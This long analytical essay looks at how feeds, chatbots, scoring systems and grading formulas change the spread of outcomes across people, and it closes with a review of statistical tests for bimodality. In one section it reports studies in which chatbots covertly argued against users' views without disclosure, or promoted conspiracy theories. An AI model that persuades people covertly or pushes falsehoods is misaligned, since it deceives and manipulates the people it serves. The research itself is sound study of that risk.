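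Suppose a feed makes 1% of users more hostile by one standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. The population's standard deviation would rise by only about half a percent. Counting very hostile people might not help much either. If the affected users started with the same mix of attitudes as everyone else, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original mean would rise only from 2.3% to 2.4%.

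A better approach is to find the most exposed people before the experiment begins and randomise within that group. With an effect that large, 16 people per group would be enough. Real effects are probably smaller, and heavy users of extreme content may be reluctant to install a researcher's software. Even so, recruiting a few hundred such people could reveal more about harm in the tail than adding many thousands of ordinary users. Piccardi and colleagues recorded what people saw for three days before changing anything, and a researcher would need that kind of data to select the most exposed people.

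Stray and colleagues instead took the rarity of bad content as a reason to add or promote good content rather than remove the bad, since removing what most people never see would have little effect on most people. This approach makes sense for reducing ordinary hostility between the parties, but it is less useful for preventing political violence, where a handful of people can do most of the damage. For the same reason, the lack of a significant average effect on support for violence is only weak evidence about those few people.

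Changes meant to bring people together might also leave some people at the extremes. Johnson and colleagues simulated an algorithm that adds links either between people who are alike or between people who differ. Most people ended up in one large cluster near the middle, but small, isolated clusters with more extreme positions survived even after the algorithm had added more links than there were people.

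### Persuasion by chatbots

Chatbots can tailor an argument to one person, so they could move people in different directions at the same time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without saying it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

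Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to talk about politics.

The chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so these figures measure movement away from a person's starting view. If there were as many supporters as opponents and each side moved 0.36 standard deviations towards the other, the gap between them would shrink by 0.72 standard deviations, but average support for the policy would stay the same. A chatbot that reinforced people's views, moving each side 0.36 standard deviations further from the other, would widen the gap by the same amount,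 also without changing average support.

The abstract gives only average effects, not how much they varied between people. This matters because the covert chatbot argued only when the topic arose, so some participants probably heard far more from it than others. If only a tenth of them ever raised the topic, and the rest didn't change at all, an average of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 in that tenth, about as large as the effect of the open conversation. If everybody heard the arguments regularly, the same average would mean that covert persuasion hardly works.

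Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the average in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower average belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief. If the average changes were about the same size in both directions, the chatbot that argued for the theory must have moved more people by a small amount and fewer by a lot.

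## What have scoring and advice systems done to the spread of outcomes?

In the feed experiments, researchers had to ask people what they thought. Loans, job applications, business profits and exam grades leave records, so they can say more precisely who gained and who lost from a scoring or advice system.

### Credit: a better predictor has losers

In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied how mortgage borrowers are affected when lenders adopt a better predictor of default. They compared a *logit* model, which adds up weighted facts about a borrower and turns the total into a probability, with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A random forest can pick up combinations of facts that a logit model misses.

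Fuster and colleagues prove, without relying on data, that a better predictor produces a *mean-preserving spread* of the old predictions, which moves values outwards without changing their average. Let y be 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays, and let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the old and new models' predictions. Suppose that each model has the lowest average squared error its technology can achieve, and that the new technology can produce every prediction the old one could, and more. Let u be the change in a person's prediction, so that ŷ₂ = ŷ₁ + u.

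Both models must get the overall default rate right, because otherwise adding a constant to every prediction would lower the error. So u averages zero. The new model's errors must also be uncorrelated with ŷ₁, since otherwise adding a small multiple of ŷ₁ to the new predictions would improve them. The same goes for the old model's errors. The difference between the two sets of errors is u, so u is uncorrelated with ŷ₁ too, and

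$$\text{Var}(\hat y_2) = \text{Var}(\hat y_1) + \text{Var}(u)$$

The variance of predicted risk rises unless the two models agree about every borrower. Because u averages zero, some borrowers look safer than before and others riskier. Real models only approximate this, since they learn from limited data and a random forest isn't strictly an extension of a logit model.

The theorem fixes the average over all borrowers, but the average within a group can change. Suppose an old model gives each of 100 borrowers a 10% risk of default, and a new one distinguishes borrowers with a 5% risk from those with a 30% risk.

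| | Majority group (80 people) | Minority group (20 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old predicted risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Number now at 5% | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Number now at 30% | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| New average predicted risk | 8.75% | 15% | 10% |
| Share who look safer | 85% | 60% | 80% |

The new model rates most people in both groups as safer, yet the minority's average predicted risk has risen by half. The effect on lending depends on the lender's cutoff. With a cutoff of 20% risk, a lender would have approved all 100 people under the old model and now refuses 20. With a cutoff of 8%, it would have approved nobody and now approves 80. So the theorem doesn't determine whether better prediction expands credit.

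Fuster and colleagues compared the risk predictions of a logit model and a random forest using records of close to 10 million US mortgages. In a summary of the work, they report that about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers had a lower predicted risk under the random forest than under the logit model, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. They then used both sets of predictions in a simple model of a credit market. With the random forest, lenders accepted slightly more borrowers, and the gap in acceptance between racial groups narrowed a little, but interest rates differed more both between groups and within them.

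No lender in the study switched models. The predictions come from real loans, but the acceptances and interest rates come from equations about how lenders would behave. The repayment records also cover only people who got a mortgage.

A new model could widen racial gaps either by inferring a borrower's race from other facts or by fitting the relationship between ordinary facts and default more closely. Fuster and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the closer fit. If they are right, stopping a model from inferring race would leave most of the gap in place.

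Other researchers have found gains for disadvantaged borrowers. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a machine-learning model of default with a widely used US credit score and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model handled poor-quality data better, so it was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers and improved their standing.

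The two findings are compatible because the studies used different benchmarks. Albanesi and Vamossy compared their model with a commercial score, while Fuster and colleagues compared theirs with a logit model fitted to the same mortgages. A benchmark that predicts poorly for people with patchy records leaves more room for those people to gain. But if standing means a place in the ranking, some borrowers must also lose in Albanesi and Vamossy's result, because the average rank is fixed and one borrower can rise only if another falls.

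### When every system fails the same person

A borrower whom one bank misjudges can try another, but this helps only if the second bank judges differently. *Systemic failure* occurs when every available system misjudges or rejects the same person. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, illustrate it with three companies hiring from ten great candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of them, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers, but if each rejects a different pair, everyone gets at least one.

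In this example, the variance would distinguish the two cases. The average number of rejections per candidate is 0.6 in both, but the variance is 1.44 in the first and 0.24 in the second. However, no single company has the data to compute it, and even someone who had the data could miss systemic failure by looking only at the mean and variance. In each of the following two populations, each of three systems gets 20% of people wrong.

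| Share of people whom | Errors independent | Errors arranged differently |
|---|---|---|
| No system gets wrong | 51.2% | 48% |
| One system gets wrong | 38.4% | 48% |
| Two systems get wrong | 9.6% | 0% |
| All three get wrong | 0.8% | 4% |
| Mean number of errors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Five times as many people in the second population are failed by all three systems. If the pattern of errors is symmetric across the three systems, their errors are also uncorrelated in every pair, so comparing systems two at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either.

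Toups and colleagues looked for systemic failure in commercial services that recognise speech, read emotions from faces or judge whether a text is positive. For each of eleven datasets, they had the predictions of three services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The "independent" column below is the product of the three error rates.

| Task | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
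|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Emotions in faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Opinions in reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On the spoken digits, all three services failed on the same recordings, about 258 of 2,000. If their errors had been independent, they would all have failed on about 53. Shared failures were more common than independent errors would produce on all eleven datasets.

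Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently, so that inaccurate systems don't look worse just because they make more errors. But this ratio can be large for accurate systems even when they rarely fail together. It is about 260 for the spoken commands and about 5 for the digits, although the digit services failed together thirteen times as often. Anyone who cares about the number of people affected needs the observed rate as well as the ratio.

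The items in these tests are recordings, pictures and texts, not people. A speaker with one failed recording may still be able to use some of the services, so 12.9% is not an estimate of the share of people who can't use speech recognition.

When a service improved, it mostly fixed errors on items that at least one other service already got right. Toups and colleagues examined the cases between 2020 and 2022 in which one of three services became more accurate by at least half a percentage point. Items that both of the other services got wrong made up 27% of the errors the service could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. Amazon's service for judging reviews cut its error rate by 2.5 percentage points in a year, a net gain of 303 reviews. It corrected 78 reviews that all three services had been getting wrong, but newly failed on 78 that the other two were also getting wrong,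 so the number of systemic failures, meaning reviews that all three got wrong, did not change.

When services fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, that is not evidence that they share data or code, because some items may be harder for all of them. Suppose three services each have an error rate of 20%, made up of 60% on a hard quarter of the items and 6.7% on the rest, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. All three will fail on 5.4% of items, nearly seven times the 0.8% expected if their errors were fully independent.

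Toups and colleagues tested this objection. Difficulty alone would explain their data only if about a quarter of items were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average, which they consider extreme. In one set of faces, the services failed together more often on pictures that human labellers disagreed about, though they also failed on some that nearly all the labellers agreed on. So difficulty explains part of the pattern. Toups and colleagues add that the hard items may be hard only for systems built in a similar way, and that knowing the reason does not help a person whom every system fails.

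Human judges' errors can be more correlated than those of models. On 656 pictures of skin lesions, two dermatologists were both right or both wrong more often, relative to what independence would predict, than two well-known models were. However, the models' joint failures varied with skin tone. They failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence would predict on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

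None of this shows that sharing components causes systemic failure, because the companies don't disclose how they built their services. The 2022 experiments by Bommasani and colleagues provide more direct evidence because the researchers built the models themselves. Training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people. Building them on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task.

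### Rejected by every employer

In hiring, the same person can be rejected by one employer after another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. From 2018 to 2022, about 3.4 million people made 4.2 million applications through it to 156 employers. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to tell the employer's current staff from other players, and the model either recommended an applicant or didn't. On average, the models didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, and applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to be considered further.

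Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had carried an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with 0.02% under the same assumption. This calculation ignores the fact that some positions rejected far more people than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for each position's own rejection rate and still found more people rejected from every position they applied to than would be expected if rejections were independent.

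The paper's abstract gives the 4% figure without the number of people behind it. Only 522 people applied exactly ten times, so the figure represents about 21 people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so they have no outcomes to compare across applications. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it is based on nearly 36,000 people.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of applicants rejected everywhere at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. They compare their data with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and co-authors sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, the rate of rejection everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs they apply for, and persistent differences would make rejections go together even if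 every employer had its own screening method. The experiment can't rule out this explanation, because Kline and co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most such differences.

A better reason to suspect the vendor is that Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Somebody who played badly one morning, because of illness or a poor internet connection, carried those results into every application during that period. If each employer had used a separate test, bad luck at one would not have counted at the next.

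Applying more widely would have lowered applicants' risk of systemic rejection. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. When the simulation was limited to jobs that similar people had applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

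The study didn't measure how good the applicants were, so it can't show how many of these rejections were mistakes. It also didn't record whom the employers hired. Game-based tests may behave differently from the language models that now read résumés.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied whether language models make the same mistakes. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and compared the models' ratings with their own. The models tended to be wrong in the same direction, and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A larger test of 71 models on multiple-choice questions had similar results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

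They then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used one of the language models, picked at random, about 20% got none. If every employer had used the same model, 75% would have got none, regardless of the number of employers.

An applicant excluded here wasn't necessarily misjudged, because all the simulated employers were filling the same job. Twenty perfect judges would choose the same quarter of applicants and also leave out 75%. Part of the 20% therefore comes from models correctly agreeing that a résumé doesn't fit. Real employers want different things, which would lower the figure. Still, an employer who switches to a rival company's model shouldn't expect an independent opinion, and if the link between accuracy and shared errors holds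 for newer models, more accurate models will be even less independent.

Researchers also dispute whether fewer systemic rejections would help applicants overall. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that when employers share an algorithm, about as many people are hired, but those who get offers have more to choose from. On that view, mixing the algorithms changes who goes without a job more than how many do. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, considers the principle that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion without merely moving it to other people. That condition is hard to meet in a single hiring round with a fixed number of vacancies. It is easier to meet over a career, because repeated lotteries give rejected applicants new chances, whereas a shared algorithm keeps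 rejecting the same people.

### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

People decide for themselves how to act on advice, which gives the same system more ways to help some and hurt others. Otis and colleagues tested this in a field experiment reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave randomly selected Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model, and compared their revenues and profits with those of entrepreneurs without access.

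The assistant had no detectable average effect. But it made entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing badly at the start perform nearly 10% worse, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15%. The effect on the weaker group was more than 0.20 standard deviations below the effect on the stronger one.

If the two groups were equal in size, a loss of 10% and a gain of 15% would average out to a gain of 2.5%, which is hard to detect amid the ordinary ups and downs of a small business. Differences between businesses would grow much more. If a weak business earned 100 a week and a strong one earned 300, those effects would change their earnings to 90 and 345. The strong business would then earn almost four times as much as the weak one, up from three times.

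Subgroup results like these deserve suspicion. A researcher who tries ten unrelated ways of dividing a sample has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when none exists. Subgroup comparisons are also imprecise. If a sample is split into equal halves, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so an experiment needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect it was designed to find.

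The Kenyan result is more credible than most. Past performance is an obvious way to divide entrepreneurs, and Otis and colleagues measured it before anyone received the assistant, so the assistant can't have influenced who counted as weak. The comparison with entrepreneurs who had no access also accounts for the tendency of struggling businesses to recover and thriving ones to slip. The evidence for a difference between the weak and strong groups is stronger than the evidence for either group's separate estimate, so "may have benefited" is the right wording for the 15%.

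Otis and colleagues' explanation is weaker. Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they put into practice. The entrepreneurs chose which suggestions to follow, so other differences between the groups could also have mattered.

Several better-known experiments suggest that AI narrows performance gaps instead. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, for example, found that an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among novices and less skilled workers, while the most skilled gained little. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* calls this pattern robust and important but warns against treating it as good news about inequality in general. The experiments compare people doing the same tasks, so they can't show what happens to inequality between occupations.

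The kind of task probably explains much of the contrast. An agent with an angry customer can use a suggested reply almost unchanged, which gives a novice the benefit of some of an expert's skill. An entrepreneur gets a list of things to try, from advertising to price cuts, and has to judge which of them suit the business, so people who already have good judgement gain more. This explanation is a guess based on two kinds of setting, and nobody has yet randomised the same people between them.

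### Rare distress among chatbot users

Some harms affect too few people to show up even in a comparison of halves. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

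Both figures come from the company's own classification of conversations, and small shares are very sensitive to classification errors. If a method wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary users, the false alarms alone would exceed 0.07%.

The figures also don't show that the chatbot caused anyone's distress. People may turn to it because they are already in crisis, and it may help some of them. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access, or with different versions of the chatbot. If one version doubled the rate from 0.15% to 0.30%, an experiment would need about 15,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An outside academic could hardly run an experiment that large, though a company with hundreds of millions of users could do so easily.

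### Exam grades in England, 2020

In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, set out to keep the distribution of grades stable. The government had cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, so schools sent in a grade for each pupil in each subject, along with a ranking of the pupils. Under the teachers' grades, about 38% of entries for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, would have received an A or A*, compared with 25% in 2019.

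Ofqual therefore used a formula. For each subject in each school, it started from the grades pupils had achieved in the previous three years and adjusted them for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the resulting grades in order of the teachers' ranking. This is the rank-order matching used to calculate the Wasserstein distance, applied school by school.

Suppose a class of 20 has a history of 10% As, 30% Bs, 40% Cs and 20% Ds, and the earlier exams require no adjustment. The formula gives out two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teacher proposed five As, eight Bs, six Cs and one D, 11 of the 20 pupils drop a grade and nobody rises. The pupil ranked third gets a B, however good their work is, because only two As are available.

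The formula did roughly what Ofqual wanted at national level. The share of A-level grades at A or A* was 27.6%, slightly above the year before. But 39.1% of grades were lower than the teacher's, 58.7% were the same, and only 2.2% were higher. Most reductions were by one grade, while 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more.

The formula disadvantaged strong pupils in schools with weak results the most. Past results are an unreliable guide to a handful of pupils, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for the smallest classes and gave them some weight in slightly larger ones, which benefited small classes. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and the proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

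The 39.1% compares the formula's grades with those of teachers, who had been generous on average, so it doesn't measure how many grades were wrong. Any method that kept national results near those of 2019 would have lowered many of the teachers' grades. Because the exams were never sat, we can't know which reductions were mistakes. The national figures also couldn't show whether the right pupils got the right grades. Two schools could swap all their grades without changing the national distribution, just as people in repeated surveys could swap opinions without changing the overall results.

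Four days after publishing the results, the authorities gave in to protests and let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. This removed the reductions but abandoned the national grade distribution that the formula had preserved. It also left pupils with cautious teachers at a disadvantage when they competed with pupils of generous teachers for the same university places.

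## How can one test whether a population has two peaks?

The usual first check is a histogram, but the number of peaks it shows depends partly on the width of its bars. The evenly split city from the first example has clusters around 38 and 62. If the bars are 30 points wide and the first starts at 5, they hold 14%, 73% and 14% of people, and the middle bar hides the trough between the clusters. Bars that are too narrow can show false peaks. In a sample of 200 people from the normal city, each one-point bar near the centre holds about six people, give or take two or three, so chance alone produces several peaks.

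A *kernel density estimate* replaces the bars with a smooth curve by placing a small bell curve on each person's score and adding them up. The analyst still has to choose the width of the bell curves, called the *bandwidth*. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) shows how much this choice matters, using the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872. An early researcher concluded from a histogram with wide bars that the printers had used two kinds of paper. The smoothed curve has four peaks with a bandwidth of 0.0028 mm and seven with 0.0015 mm.

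A formal test compares the split in the data with what chance would produce under a *null hypothesis*, an assumption that the analyst keeps unless the data contradict it. The methods below differ in both their null hypotheses and their calculations.

### The dip test

Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test, published in 1985, has the null hypothesis that the population has one peak. The peak can be anywhere, and the distribution can be lopsided. The test works because the cumulative distribution of a one-peaked population gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.

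1. Draw the cumulative distribution of the sample, $F_n$.
2. Among all curves that steepen up to some point and flatten afterwards, find the one closest to $F_n$.
3. Measure the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This is the *dip*.
4. Draw many samples of the same size from a flat distribution and calculate the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these samples whose dip is at least as large as the real one.

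In symbols, if H stands for any one-peaked cumulative distribution and s for a score,

$$\text{dip} = \min_{H}\ \Big(\text{largest value of } |H(s)-F_n(s)| \text{ over all } s\Big)$$

The fourth step uses a flat distribution because it is the one-peaked shape that is hardest to tell apart from a two-peaked one, since even a slight dent gives it two peaks. This makes the test less likely to report two peaks by mistake when the real population is bell-shaped.

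With everyone's score known, the dip is 0 for the normal city, about 0.07 for the evenly split city and about 0.02 for the city with the small low group. The last figure is low because the dip a cluster produces can't exceed half the cluster's share of the population. Spreading half of the low group very thinly over a long stretch to the left of everyone else, and the other half over a long stretch to the right, would leave a single peak and change the cumulative share at any score by at most half the group's share. The dip needed for significance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting the small low group takes roughly ten times as many people as detecting the even split.

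### Silverman's bandwidth test

In 1981 Bernard Silverman turned the problem of choosing a bandwidth into a test of the null hypothesis that the population has one peak.

1. Find the *critical bandwidth*, the smallest one at which the smoothed curve has a single peak. With bell-shaped smoothing, raising the bandwidth never adds a peak.
2. Draw new samples from that curve. This means picking people at random with replacement, adding normal noise with a standard deviation equal to the critical bandwidth, and rescaling the results to restore the original variance.
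3. Find the critical bandwidth of each new sample. The p-value is the share of new samples that need more smoothing than the real one.

Smoothing with bandwidth h widens a cluster's standard deviation from 5 to √(25 + h²). In the evenly split city, the two peaks merge when this standard deviation reaches 12, so the critical bandwidth is 10.9 points. In the city with the small low group, the critical bandwidth is 11.0. By this measure the low group stands out as much as the even split does, although its dip is only a third as large. Silverman's test should therefore be better than the dip test at finding small, distant groups.

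A few scores far from everyone else can determine the critical bandwidth, and the original version of the test rejects the hypothesis of a single peak too rarely, even in large samples. Peter Hall and Matthew York proposed a correction in 2001, but the analyst must specify in advance which part of the scale to search for peaks.

Silverman's test can also take two or more peaks as its null hypothesis. Researchers who applied it to the stamps settled on seven peaks. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found four with a new test that measures *excess mass*, which is proportional to the dip when the null hypothesis is one peak. They compare the data's excess mass with that of samples drawn from a smoothed version of the data, rather than from a flat distribution. The smoothed version has only as many peaks as the null hypothesis allows.

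### One component or two

Someone who suspects that a population contains two kinds of people can model them directly. The analyst fits one normal curve to the scores, then a mixture of two, and compares the fits. A single curve has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. The mixture has five: two means, two standard deviations and the share of people in the first cluster. Because the mixture includes the single curve as a special case, its best fit is never worse, and the comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. Two common ways to do this are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

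$$\text{AIC} = 2k-2\log L \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = k\log n-2\log L$$

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of people, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. The model with the lower value is preferred. The mixture has the lower AIC if it raises 2 log L by more than 6. With 1,000 people, it has the lower BIC if the increase is more than 20.7.

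The null hypothesis here is that the population follows a single normal curve, which is a much narrower claim than that it has a single peak. Incomes, for example, have a long upper tail, so two normal curves may fit them better than one even if their distribution has only one peak.

A population made up of two normal components may still have only one peak. The rule given earlier, that two equal normal clusters need centres more than two standard deviations apart to produce two peaks, follows from the shape of the bell curve. By symmetry, the density is level at the midpoint between the centres, which is a trough if the curve bends upwards there and a peak if it bends downwards. A bell curve bends upwards only at points more than one standard deviation from its centre, so the midpoint is a trough only if it lies more than one standard deviation from both centres.

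Clusters of unequal size have to be further apart than equal ones to produce two peaks, because the slope of the larger cluster can hide the smaller one. If the smaller cluster has 10% of the population, it has its own peak only when the centres are more than 3.3 standard deviations apart. For a cluster with 1%, the threshold is 4.1.

### The bimodality coefficient

The simplest method uses only skewness and kurtosis:

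$$BC = \frac{\text{skewness}^2+1}{\text{kurtosis}}$$

The bimodality coefficient reaches its maximum of 1 only when everyone has one of two scores. A flat distribution gives 5/9, or about 0.556, and analysts take anything higher as a sign of two peaks. When they work from a sample, they also apply a small correction for its size. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, point out that nobody can derive how the coefficient varies by chance, so the flat distribution serves as a benchmark and not as the null hypothesis of a proper significance test.

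| Population | Peaks | Skewness² | Kurtosis | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Even split | 2 | 0 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| Small low group (10%) | 2 | 4.40 | 6.71 | 0.80 |
| Chi-square, one degree of freedom | 1 | 8 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Equal clusters at 38 and 62, standard deviation 9 | 2 | 0 | 2.18 | 0.46 |
| Low group of only 1% | 2 | 5.66 | 17.3 | 0.39 |
| Equal numbers giving each rating from 1 to 5 | None (flat) | 0 | 1.7 | 0.59 |

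The coefficient classifies the three example cities correctly but misclassifies the other four populations. The chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, has a single peak at zero, but its long upper tail makes it skewed enough to push the coefficient over the cut-off. The clusters with a standard deviation of 9 are 2.7 standard deviations apart, which is far enough to produce two peaks, but equal clusters must be 3.7 standard deviations apart for the coefficient to exceed the cut-off of 5/9.

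No other cut-off would solve the problem, because the two-peaked and flat cities that an earlier section matched on skewness and kurtosis both score 5/9, as does any other population with those values.

### How often the tests are right

Kreider (2026), in *Evaluating Spacing Tests of Multi-Modality*, simulated two normal clusters of 250 people each and gradually moved them apart. A second peak appears at a separation of two standard deviations, but the excess-mass test of Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues reliably detected the split only at 2.7, Silverman's test at 2.8 and the dip test at 3.0. Larger samples allow the tests to detect smaller separations. In *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, which used 31,000 observations, the dip test usually gave a significant result from about 2.4 standard deviations.

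Kreider also counted false alarms in samples of 300 from one-peaked populations. At the 5% level, the dip test and Silverman's test flagged no normal samples and close to the expected share of flat ones (4.9% and 6.0%). The excess-mass test flagged 2.3% of normal samples but 23% of flat ones. Kreider's own tests look for wide gaps between neighbouring scores. The best of them detected the split at about 2.6 standard deviations, but they reported several peaks in more than 90% of flat samples. This is a serious drawback for auditing scores, because many systems report percentile ranks, which are flat by construction.

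Small clusters are much harder to detect. Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, ran 17,600 simulations to help psychologists tell whether people's responses come from one mental process or two. The last column below gives their approximate results for the dip test with 2,000 unskewed observations. The other columns follow from the formulas for two normal clusters of equal width. All distances are in standard deviations of a single cluster.

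| Share in the smaller cluster | Distance at which a second peak appears | Distance at which the coefficient passes 5/9 | Distance at which the dip test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7 |

In one population that Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues tested, 5% of people form a tight cluster far from the rest. At the 5% significance level, the dip test missed this cluster in all 500 samples of 200 people. Silverman's original test detected it in 37% of samples, the researchers' own test in 28%, and Silverman's test with Hall and York's correction in 100%. The comparison somewhat favours the corrected test, because the researchers specified which interval it should search. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a lopsided mixture, where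 the dip test gave a p-value of 0.234 and Silverman's test gave one below 0.002.

For larger clusters, the original Silverman test can do much worse than the dip test. In another simulated population, half the people were in one cluster and the rest were spread more widely around a second centre. With samples of 100, the dip test detected the split 95% of the time and Silverman's original test 6%. With the correction, Silverman's test detected it every time. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) reports that Silverman's test has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples, but the SAS program it describes uses the uncorrected version by default, so an analyst should check which version the software runs.

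The correction also raises more false alarms. In the ten one-peaked populations that Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues tried, the dip test gave false alarms in at most 1.2% of samples at the 5% level. The corrected Silverman test reached 11.8% in one case, and their own test reached 8.8%.

Mixture comparison did badly in Freeman and Dale's simulations, where comparison by AIC wrongly favoured two components in 81% of the populations that had only one. But in four-fifths of those populations, they had raised normally distributed values to a power between 2 and 5, so a single normal curve was the wrong shape for the data. The method is more reliable when the data do come from one normal curve. *The Bimodality Index* reports a low rate of false positives for BIC in that case.

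The dip test gave no false alarms in Freeman and Dale's simulations and detected about 60% of the mixtures. The 60% figure understates how well it detects two peaks, because some of the mixtures it missed had only one. Freeman and Dale counted every mixture as bimodal, even those with centres only one standard deviation apart.

### Very large samples and rounded scores

For a company with millions of users, even a tiny second peak becomes statistically significant. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, propose a standardised dip that is easier to compare across samples of different sizes. They take the sample's dip, subtract the average dip of same-sized samples drawn from a flat distribution, and divide by the standard deviation of those dips. A result above 1.85 counts as more than one peak. On 88,528 distributions of YouTube users' political leanings, this rule agreed with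 the ordinary dip test 99.9% of the time.

Standardising doesn't make the test less sensitive in large samples, so Di Martino and colleagues also suggest averaging the results from many small random subsamples. In their example of a population with a barely visible second peak, the ordinary test detects the peak in a sample of 100,000 but not in a sample of 1,000, while the subsampled version doesn't detect it in either.

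They describe the large-sample result as a false positive and say that slight skewness can also cause one. But skewness alone shouldn't, since the null hypothesis allows any one-peaked shape, and their simulations of a normal population produced no false alarms in samples above 1,000. In their example, the test detects a real but small peak. Whether such a peak matters depends on who is in it. A subsample of 100 would include only about one person from a group that makes up 1% of the population, so an auditor looking for people whom a system has left far behind should not use subsampling.

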